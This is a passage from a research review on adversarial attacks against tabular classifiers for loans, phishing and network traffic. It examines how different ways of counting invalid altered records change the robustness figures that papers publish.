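Without the column-freezing step, CaFA reached 67.0% on phishing and did about as well as before on the other two datasets. Against TabNet, it beat MoEvA2 by 5 to 13 percentage points. The comparison disadvantages PGD and C-PGD because their distance limit was so large that it hardly constrained them. They fooled the network almost every time, but a tighter limit might have kept more of their records valid.

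Changing the rules had a bigger effect on the bank data than changing the attack. Under Valiant's rules, CaFA succeeded against the same network on 87.8% of bank records, compared with 27.3% under the denial constraints. On Adult the figures were 83.2% and 32.4%, and on phishing 87.6% and 58.5%. The rates under Valiant's rules are probably too high, at least for the bank data, because those rules let through more than nine in ten planted errors. The rates under the denial constraints may be too low, since those constraints also reject genuine records.

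These results complicate Ben-Tov and colleagues' dispute with Sheatsley's team over whether rules protect a model. The 87.6% figure is good evidence that Valiant's rules don't protect one. But when Ben-Tov's team lengthened the list of denial constraints for the bank data, CaFA's success fell from about 78% to about 30%, so stricter rules did make the attack harder. Part of that fall may come from the solver, which has more to repair under a longer list and doesn't check whether the repaired record still fools the model.

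Ben-Tov's team also tried to turn altered records into working web pages. They took 11 phishing pages from PhishTank and edited each page's code and address by hand to match the attack's output. The best versions of the attack evaded the detector with about 55% of the pages. For one page, the team made the address one character longer with one digit fewer and added a mailto function in code that never ran. The page looked the same to visitors. CaFA did no better with the denial constraints than without them, partly because they lacked the rules about links, but keeping the number of changed columns small helped.

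### Attackers who do not know the rules

All these attacks are given the rules, which a real attacker may not know. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper that introduced CAA, tested ten threat models, combining five levels of access to the model with whether or not the attacker knows the domain's rules. At the highest level of access the attacker can see inside the model, and at the next can only query it. At the other three, the attacker has no access to the model and instead trains a substitute on the same training data, on a tenth of it, or on separate data of the same kind, then attacks the substitute and tries the results on the real model.

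Attackers who knew the rules could fool ordinary networks for loans and phishing addresses without the training data, by crafting records against a substitute model trained on entirely separate data. On the botnet data, these transferred attacks failed against every network. When the attackers did not know the rules, transferred attacks failed completely, and Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge".

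That conclusion is too strong. The study counts every invalid record as a failed attack, and an attack that ignores the equations in the loan data almost never satisfies them. The attackers who train a substitute model have a dataset with the right columns, so they could run FastADC on it themselves. They could get the instalment formula from any loan calculator.

Two other experiments cover attackers who know only some of the rules, a case the study leaves out. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA with the column types and ranges but without the learned relationships. Its valid success rate was 47.4% on phishing, 16.0% on the bank data and 20.4% on Adult, between three fifths and four fifths of its rate with those relationships. In Zeng and colleagues' loan experiment, repairing little more than the instalment made 73% of the flips valid, up from almost none. An attacker loses some successes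 by missing an inequality but can lose nearly all of them by missing an equation.

This matters only to an attacker who writes the columns directly. A borrower who asks for 9,500 does not need to know the formula, because the lender's software calculates the instalment.

### Does anyone check?

Researchers mostly assume that deployed systems reject impossible records. Sheatsley and colleagues and Simonetto and colleagues rely on this assumption, but neither team checks it against a system in use. Zeng and colleagues make it too, but the clipping defence they tested treats one column at a time, so it would let through an impossible record such as a loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 332.14. Under the attack that obeyed all the rules, clipping lowered PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. A defence that checks records against the rules would have been more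 relevant to test.

If nobody checks whether a record is possible, an unconstrained attack may be realistic, depending on how the record reaches the model. Phishing and botnet detectors compute their columns from real pages and traffic, so an outsider can't give them an impossible row, even without a check.

A loan application is different because the applicant fills in some of the columns. A 25-year-old can claim 30 years of employment, and if the lender never compares age with years of employment, the impossible record reaches the model. A test that discards such a record understates the risk. A lender would be even more exposed if it accepted finished records from a broker, with the loan amount and the instalment as separate entries, and trusted both.

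The records that threaten a deployed model are therefore those in

$$S \cap A(T_{\text{op}})$$

where $S$ is what the attacker can submit and $T_{\text{op}}$ is the operator's own list of checks. For a phishing page, $S$ contains only possible records. For the fields on a form, $S$ may contain almost anything, and the operator's list decides what gets through.

Operators have a reason to keep the list of enforced rules short, because strict rules also reject genuine records. On a network with a million connections a day, a false-rejection rate of 1.7% means 17,000 false alarms a day. A bank that enforced CaFA's 5,000 rules would turn away nearly one genuine client in eight. So deployed checks, where they exist, probably let through more impossible records than the stricter research lists do.

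### Detecting attacks as anomalies

An operator without a list of rules can look for records that seem unusual. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) tests two such detectors, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, on records that had fooled tree-based models. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct genuine records, and it reconstructs unusual ones badly. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that it can separate from the rest in a few splits.

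The data described Twitter users (hateful or not), intensive-care patients, and video broadcasts. The attacks kept values within valid ranges and did not change frozen columns. On the hospital data, they also adjusted dependent columns, using a regression model to predict each one from the other columns. This is another way for an attacker to learn rules from data, though a prediction only approximates an exact formula.

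Results ranged from complete detection to none. On the Twitter data, both detectors caught every record from the Boundary attack. With HopSkipJump, they caught all the records disguised as non-hateful users for two of the four target models and none for the other two. The autoencoder caught 85–100% of the altered video records, except for one class under the Boundary attack, where it caught none. On the hospital data, most attacks that used a substitute model were much harder to detect. The false-alarm rate was between 0.2% and 3.8%, depending on the dataset and class.

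The autoencoder flagged many altered records that were still close to the originals, which is another reason to doubt that a perturbation budget measures how conspicuous an altered record is.

Itzhakev and colleagues found that comparing a record only with genuine records of the class the model assigned to it often improves detection. A disguised defaulter may look normal among all borrowers but odd among those who repaid. They tested this on SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributed to a prediction. For attacks on the random forest for video data, the narrower comparison detected 66.6% of Boundary records and 87.6% of HopSkipJump records, while a comparison with all genuine records detected none. But for two other attacks on the same forest, narrowing the comparison reduced detection from 13.8% and 17.0% to zero.

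None of the seven attacks was designed to evade the detectors. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder could penalize its reconstruction error during the search, just as C-PGD penalizes broken rules. Detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who expected the check.

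## What published robustness numbers can and cannot show

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same model, check the same rules, and still publish very different robust accuracies because they count invalid records differently.

### One attack, three robust accuracies

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 records correctly and an attack alters all of them. The attack flips the model's prediction for 900, but only 50 of those altered records are valid. Of the 100 altered records whose predictions don't flip, 60 are valid.

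| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Not flipped | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A researcher who ignores validity reports a robust accuracy of 10%, because the model classifies 100 of the 1,000 records correctly. One who counts every invalid record as a failed attack reports 95%, because only the 50 valid flips count as errors. One who discards the invalid records reports about 55%, because the model classifies 60 of the remaining 110 correctly.

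Now suppose that a constraint-aware attack finds valid flips for 800 of the same records, which puts robust accuracy at 20%. The unconstrained attack made the model look 10 points too weak under one way of counting and 75 points too strong under the other. Authors who write that unconstrained attacks overstate vulnerability and those who write that they overstate robustness can therefore both be right about the same experiment, because they may be counting differently.

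Of the three figures, only the 95% is a guaranteed bound on the true robust accuracy. Each valid flip proves that one record is vulnerable, so robust accuracy under these rules and this budget is at most 95%. The constraint-aware attack lowers that upper bound to 20%, or to 15% if none of its 800 successes are among the original 50. The 10% would be a lower bound if the unconstrained attack found every possible flip, but PGD can miss some. The 55% is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because its denominator depends on how many of the attack's outputs are valid. If the other 40 unflipped records had also come out valid, the figure would have been 100 out of 150, or 67%, even though the attack would have fooled the model just as often.

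The counts in Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework give the same three figures for real models, but only for the records the researchers attacked.

| Attack and model | Validity ignored | Invalid counts as defended | Only valid records scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 10% | 95% | 55% |
| PGD, CTU-13 network | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| PGD, LCLD network | 77.8% | 100% | undefined |
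| Papernot, URL forest | 88.8% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

How invalid records are counted hardly matters for the phishing forest, where most of the attack's successes were valid. For the botnet detector, it makes the difference between 0% and 100%, and scoring only valid records would be impossible because the attack produced none.

By default, robustness evaluations count invalid records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of all generated records that are misclassified, whether or not they are valid. *TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, counts successes the same way. Silva and colleagues cite two security studies, from 2024 and 2025, that score models on invalid records.

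*Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *TabularBench* count an attack as failed if it produces an invalid record. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues replace each invalid record with the original, which the model had classified correctly. The attack in the worked example succeeds 5% of the time under this rule, but 90% of the time under the formula in the 2025 review, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy also helped write.

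### Scoring only the valid records

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) score only the records that comply with the rules. They study whether kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to each training record, are naturally harder to fool than neural networks. Most of their experiments use images. For tables, they run CaFA, the attack that learns its rules from data, on phishing, bank marketing and Adult income records.

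They tested a neural network and two kernel machines. One kernel machine, kernel ridge regression (KRR), uses a fixed measure of similarity. The other, a recursive feature machine (RFM), learns which columns matter most for similarity. The table gives accuracy on the bank data, first after CaFA's search and then after the solver repaired the records that broke a rule.

| Budget | Network, search | Network, repair | KRR, search | KRR, repair |
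| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 87.8% | – | 89.7% | – |
| 0.01 | 90.3% | 84.3% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| 0.03 | 89.5% | 80.8% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.075 | 78.5% | 64.6% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

The smallest attack appears to raise the network's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.3%, and KRR seems to improve as the attack grows. An attack that leaves a record alone when it can do no harm cannot raise accuracy over a fixed set of records. The set probably changed because records that broke a rule during the search dropped out of the count.

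The repair figures support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell after the repair in all 27 combinations of dataset, model and budget, even though repairs of this kind usually undo some of an attack's successes. Many records that the search had flipped but made invalid probably counted as successes once the solver had fixed them.

Yadav and colleagues don't give the number of compliant records, so nobody can convert their figures to another convention, which could change how the models compare. On the phishing data at the smallest budget, the network scored 42.0% after repair and the RFM 63.5%. Suppose that half of the network's records and 90% of the RFM's were compliant, and that before the attack both models had classified the excluded records as accurately as the rest. Counting invalid records as defended would then give about 68% for the network and 67% for the RFM. The true shares may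 instead be nearly equal, in which case the RFM's lead is real.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on the phishing and bank data, but less robust on Adult. Their own figures show that the result depends on which kernel machine is used. The RFM clearly beats the network on phishing, but KRR scores only 31.1% at the smallest budget, 11 points below the network. On the bank data, KRR scores highest at all three budgets, while the RFM trails the network at two.

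Their image experiments checked PGD, which follows the classifier's gradients, against SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. One type of kernel classifier kept 84.6% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA with the same budget, because its gradients were a poor guide for PGD. The tabular experiments had no such check, since they used only CaFA, which also follows gradients.

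### Discounting implausible records

AURORA, Silva and colleagues' evaluation tool, uses a fourth way of counting. It keeps every record but discounts attacks whose records lie far from the originals. On their intrusion detector, the discount cut the misclassification rate of unconstrained HopSkipJump from 81.8% to 0.12% but left the rate for the repaired version of the attack unchanged at 42.9%.

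A2PM, an attack designed for tables, did better than either version. Vitorino, one of AURORA's developers, had created it with others. It learns the usual range of each numerical column and which categories occur together, then makes small changes within those ranges and swaps whole combinations of categories. It made the classifier misclassify 89.2% of the connections and took 0.17 seconds, whereas unconstrained HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. A2PM also made about 623 of the 737 malicious connections it attacked (84.5%) look harmless. This second figure is more worrying because the 89.2% also includes harmless connections that the attack turned into false alarms.

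AURORA combines three measures into a score out of 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{S + M + D}{3}$$

Here $S$ is the discounted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, $M$ is the discounted misclassification rate, and $D$ is the relative fall in accuracy, which AURORA doesn't discount. The worst-case score uses the most damaging attack for each measure.

| Attacks used | $S$ | $M$ | $D$ | Worst-case score |
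| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 0.12 | 81.07 | 73 |
| Suited to tables | 84.53 | 89.20 | 88.62 | 13 |

On AURORA's scale, a score of 61 to 80 means "robust" and a score of 20 or below means "not robust". The detector was the same in both rows. Discounting removed the impossible records from $S$ and $M$, but it could not add the valid records that the unconstrained attacks had never searched for.

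If every attack is so implausible that $S$ and $M$ are close to zero, the score also can't fall below about 67, because $D$ is at most 100 and counts for a third of it. A model that misclassified every attacked record would therefore still count as "robust".

The standard score averages over all the attacks, so a tester can make a model look safer by adding attacks that don't work. The score was 65 with the suitable methods, but these included ZOO, which didn't change any predictions. Without ZOO, the average would be about 54.

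AURORA's threshold for a plausible record is also lenient. It adds 2 for each categorical column to the typical size of the numerical ones, so every category in a record can change. The repaired HopSkipJump records lay at a typical distance of 4.0, which equals the distance added by changing both the protocol and the connection state. Silva and colleagues repaired those two columns separately and left dependencies between columns to future work, so some of the 42.9% may be UDP connections that ended in a reset, which only TCP has.

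### How many attacks follow the rules

The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives the best available count of how often researchers consider validity. They searched four databases, followed citations, and kept 53 studies that proposed a new attack on tabular models. In 44 of these, the researchers considered in some way whether the altered records were feasible.

| Kind of rule | Studies that enforce it, of 53 |
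| --- | --- |
| Types, ranges and encodings | 38 |
| Frozen columns | 33 |
| Relationships between columns | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

83% of the studies considered feasibility, but only about a quarter enforced all three kinds of rule. Researchers least often enforce relationships between columns, such as the instalment formula.

Enforcement was weak in some of the 28 studies. Nineteen used explicit methods such as projections, solvers or penalties. Thirteen, including some of those nineteen, used methods that should preserve relationships but don't check them, mostly generative models that learn what real records look like. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such generators broke a rule.

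Little can be inferred from these counts about robustness numbers in general, because the review excluded studies that tested models with established attacks, and those produce many of the published figures. Someone who takes PGD from a software library to test a credit model may have thought less about what makes tables different than someone who invents an attack for them. The share of robustness tests that enforce rules is therefore probably lower than the review's figures suggest.

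Success measures also vary. Besides success rates and robust accuracy, six studies reported a ratio of the model's accuracy on altered and original records, and three reported a mean probability of success. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, only the overdraft study by Ghamizi and colleagues measured success by how much money the bank would lose. The 53 studies used 61 datasets, more than half of which appeared in only one study each, so even papers that count invalid records the same way often report attacks on different data.

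### A benchmark with one rule for counting

Simonetto and colleagues built *TabularBench* to make such results comparable. They found only five public datasets with real records, two classes and known relationships between columns: LCLD, CTU-13, URL, WiDS and the Windows malware data. They trained the five types of network described earlier, with and without adversarial training, and with seven choices of extra training data (including none). They evaluated more than 200 of the resulting models with CAA.

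The benchmark tests every model with the same rules, standard budget and counting method, and only valid flips lower the score. The score is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, like the 95% in the worked example, but it comes from a much stronger search.

Performance on ordinary data was a poor guide to security. The five ordinary loan networks had nearly the same AUC, between 0.709 and 0.722, but their robust accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 53.6%. The correlation between ordinary and robust accuracy was 0.15 across the loan models with standard training and rose to 0.76 after adversarial training. Part of that rise may be automatic, because robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same class, and a model that flags almost no loans scores low on both.

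Extra training data helped many networks, but no method of generating it was best everywhere. In 20 pairings of network and dataset with adversarial training, the version without extra data was the most robust only four times. Cutmix, the simplest method, was the most robust seven times, more than any other. It builds a new row by taking half the columns from one record and half from another of the same class. Unless someone repairs the row, it can combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment, so training on impossible records may again have been useful.

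The benchmark paper also states that disregarding the rules "overestimates robustness", which at first seems to contradict the subset argument. In its plots, the RLN loan networks are roughly 60–70% accurate under the attack that ignores the rules and anywhere from 0% to about 60% accurate under the one that obeys them. The difference is probably due to how the benchmark counts invalid records. If it turns them back into their originals, an attack that produces mostly invalid records leaves the accuracy almost unchanged.

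A shared procedure still has limits. *TabularBench* measures distance only in the Euclidean norm, uses only CAA, and acknowledges that it lacks attacks tailored to each defence. Robust accuracy on one class also doesn't reveal false alarms. After training with synthetic data, some VIME networks labelled all CTU-13 traffic as botnet traffic. *TabularBench* leaves these failures out of its main figures and lists precision and recall in an appendix, which readers of the leaderboard need to check.

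The benchmark reports a robust accuracy of 50.3% for the ordinary STG network on the WiDS hospital data, while *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports 63.8%. The attack is the same, and the network's accuracy without an attack should not have changed. The benchmark's table also lists 50.3% for VIME, so the difference may come from a copying error.

### A credit model under PGD

A recent financial study shows how much of a result can depend on rules the researcher may not have enforced. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network for predicting loan defaults, using PGD and its one-step predecessor, FGSM. The attacks could move each standardised column by up to 0.05 standard deviations.

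| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |

Baviskar describes the changes as "plausibility-bounded", with the intention that each column stays within a set range and categories such as card type stay fixed. A projector is meant to enforce these rules by moving an altered record back to the nearest permitted one. But Baviskar writes that the study enforces the rule on categories "conceptually", and presents the projector as an optional step after FGSM. The published PGD formula includes only the projection that keeps the record within the perturbation budget.

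Even if the projector had run every time, it would have checked each column separately. Baviskar acknowledges that the constraints don't yet include business rules or conditions that involve several columns. PGD could therefore change a loan amount without changing the instalment to match. Baviskar doesn't name the dataset, so readers can't tell whether it contains related columns like these. Baviskar also doesn't give the share of valid records.

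The results show that small, coordinated shifts in the network's inputs make it noticeably worse at ranking borrowers. If PGD comes close to a perfect attack on a small network, they also give a rough idea of the worst case, by the subset argument. They don't show that any borrower could cause this decline.

The rise of about 5% in expected loss needs even more care, because it probably measures what the model predicts rather than what the bank loses. Baviskar multiplies each loan's probability of default, which probably comes from the model, by the amount at risk and the share the bank would lose. The attack pushes every record towards the wrong class, so it makes good borrowers look riskier and defaulters look safer. Suppose it raises the predicted probability by one point for 80 borrowers who will repay and lowers it by one point for 20 who won't. The average prediction goes up, and so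 does the expected loss if the loans are the same size. That increase comes entirely from the good borrowers, who have no reason to make themselves look risky, while disguising the defaulters lowers the total.

The evidence for the study's defence is also weaker than its summary suggests. Adversarial training raised the AUC from about 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 under PGD. PGD therefore disrupted the network's ranking of borrowers equally with or without the training, lowering the AUC by 0.077 in both cases. The training did improve calibration under attack, reducing the error from 0.081 to about 0.03.

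### What a paper has to report

A robustness figure means little without the counts behind it. For an attack that returns one altered record per original, a reader needs only the shares of records that are misclassified (M), valid (C) and both (C&M). In the worked example these are 90%, 11% and 5%. The remaining shares follow by subtraction, and the reader can then calculate robust accuracy under any of the conventions. Subtraction doesn't work for attacks like MoEvA2 that return many candidates per original, because one candidate may be valid and another misclassified. MoEvA2's rates for the malware forest were 100%, 100% and 39.30%, which would imply that −60.7% of the records were neither valid nor misclassified. For such attacks, the rate that matters is C&M as a share of all original records.

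Readers also need to know which records the researcher attacked. A loan model's false alarms and missed defaults are different problems, and a combined total doesn't show how common each is. Precision and recall, measured without an attack at the same decision threshold, show whether a model scores well only because it flags everything.

A paper should give its rules in full, with their source and the share of genuine records that satisfy them. It should list the frozen columns and explain why each is frozen. For the distance limit, it should specify the norm, how the columns are scaled, and whether changes to computed columns count towards the limit.

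The most informative detail a paper can give about its attack is whether the attack applies the rules during the search, after it, or never. The paper should also plot valid success against search length. If it includes record-by-record results from a second attack of a different kind, readers can count the records on which at least one attack succeeded. They can't get that count from an average across attacks, such as AURORA's standard score.

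Publishing the altered records lets others correct a result later. Of the 61 attacks in the 2025 review, only 21 had public code. Silva and colleagues released both their tool and the records it produced, so anyone who doubts the 42.9% figure can remove the UDP connections that end in a reset and recalculate it.
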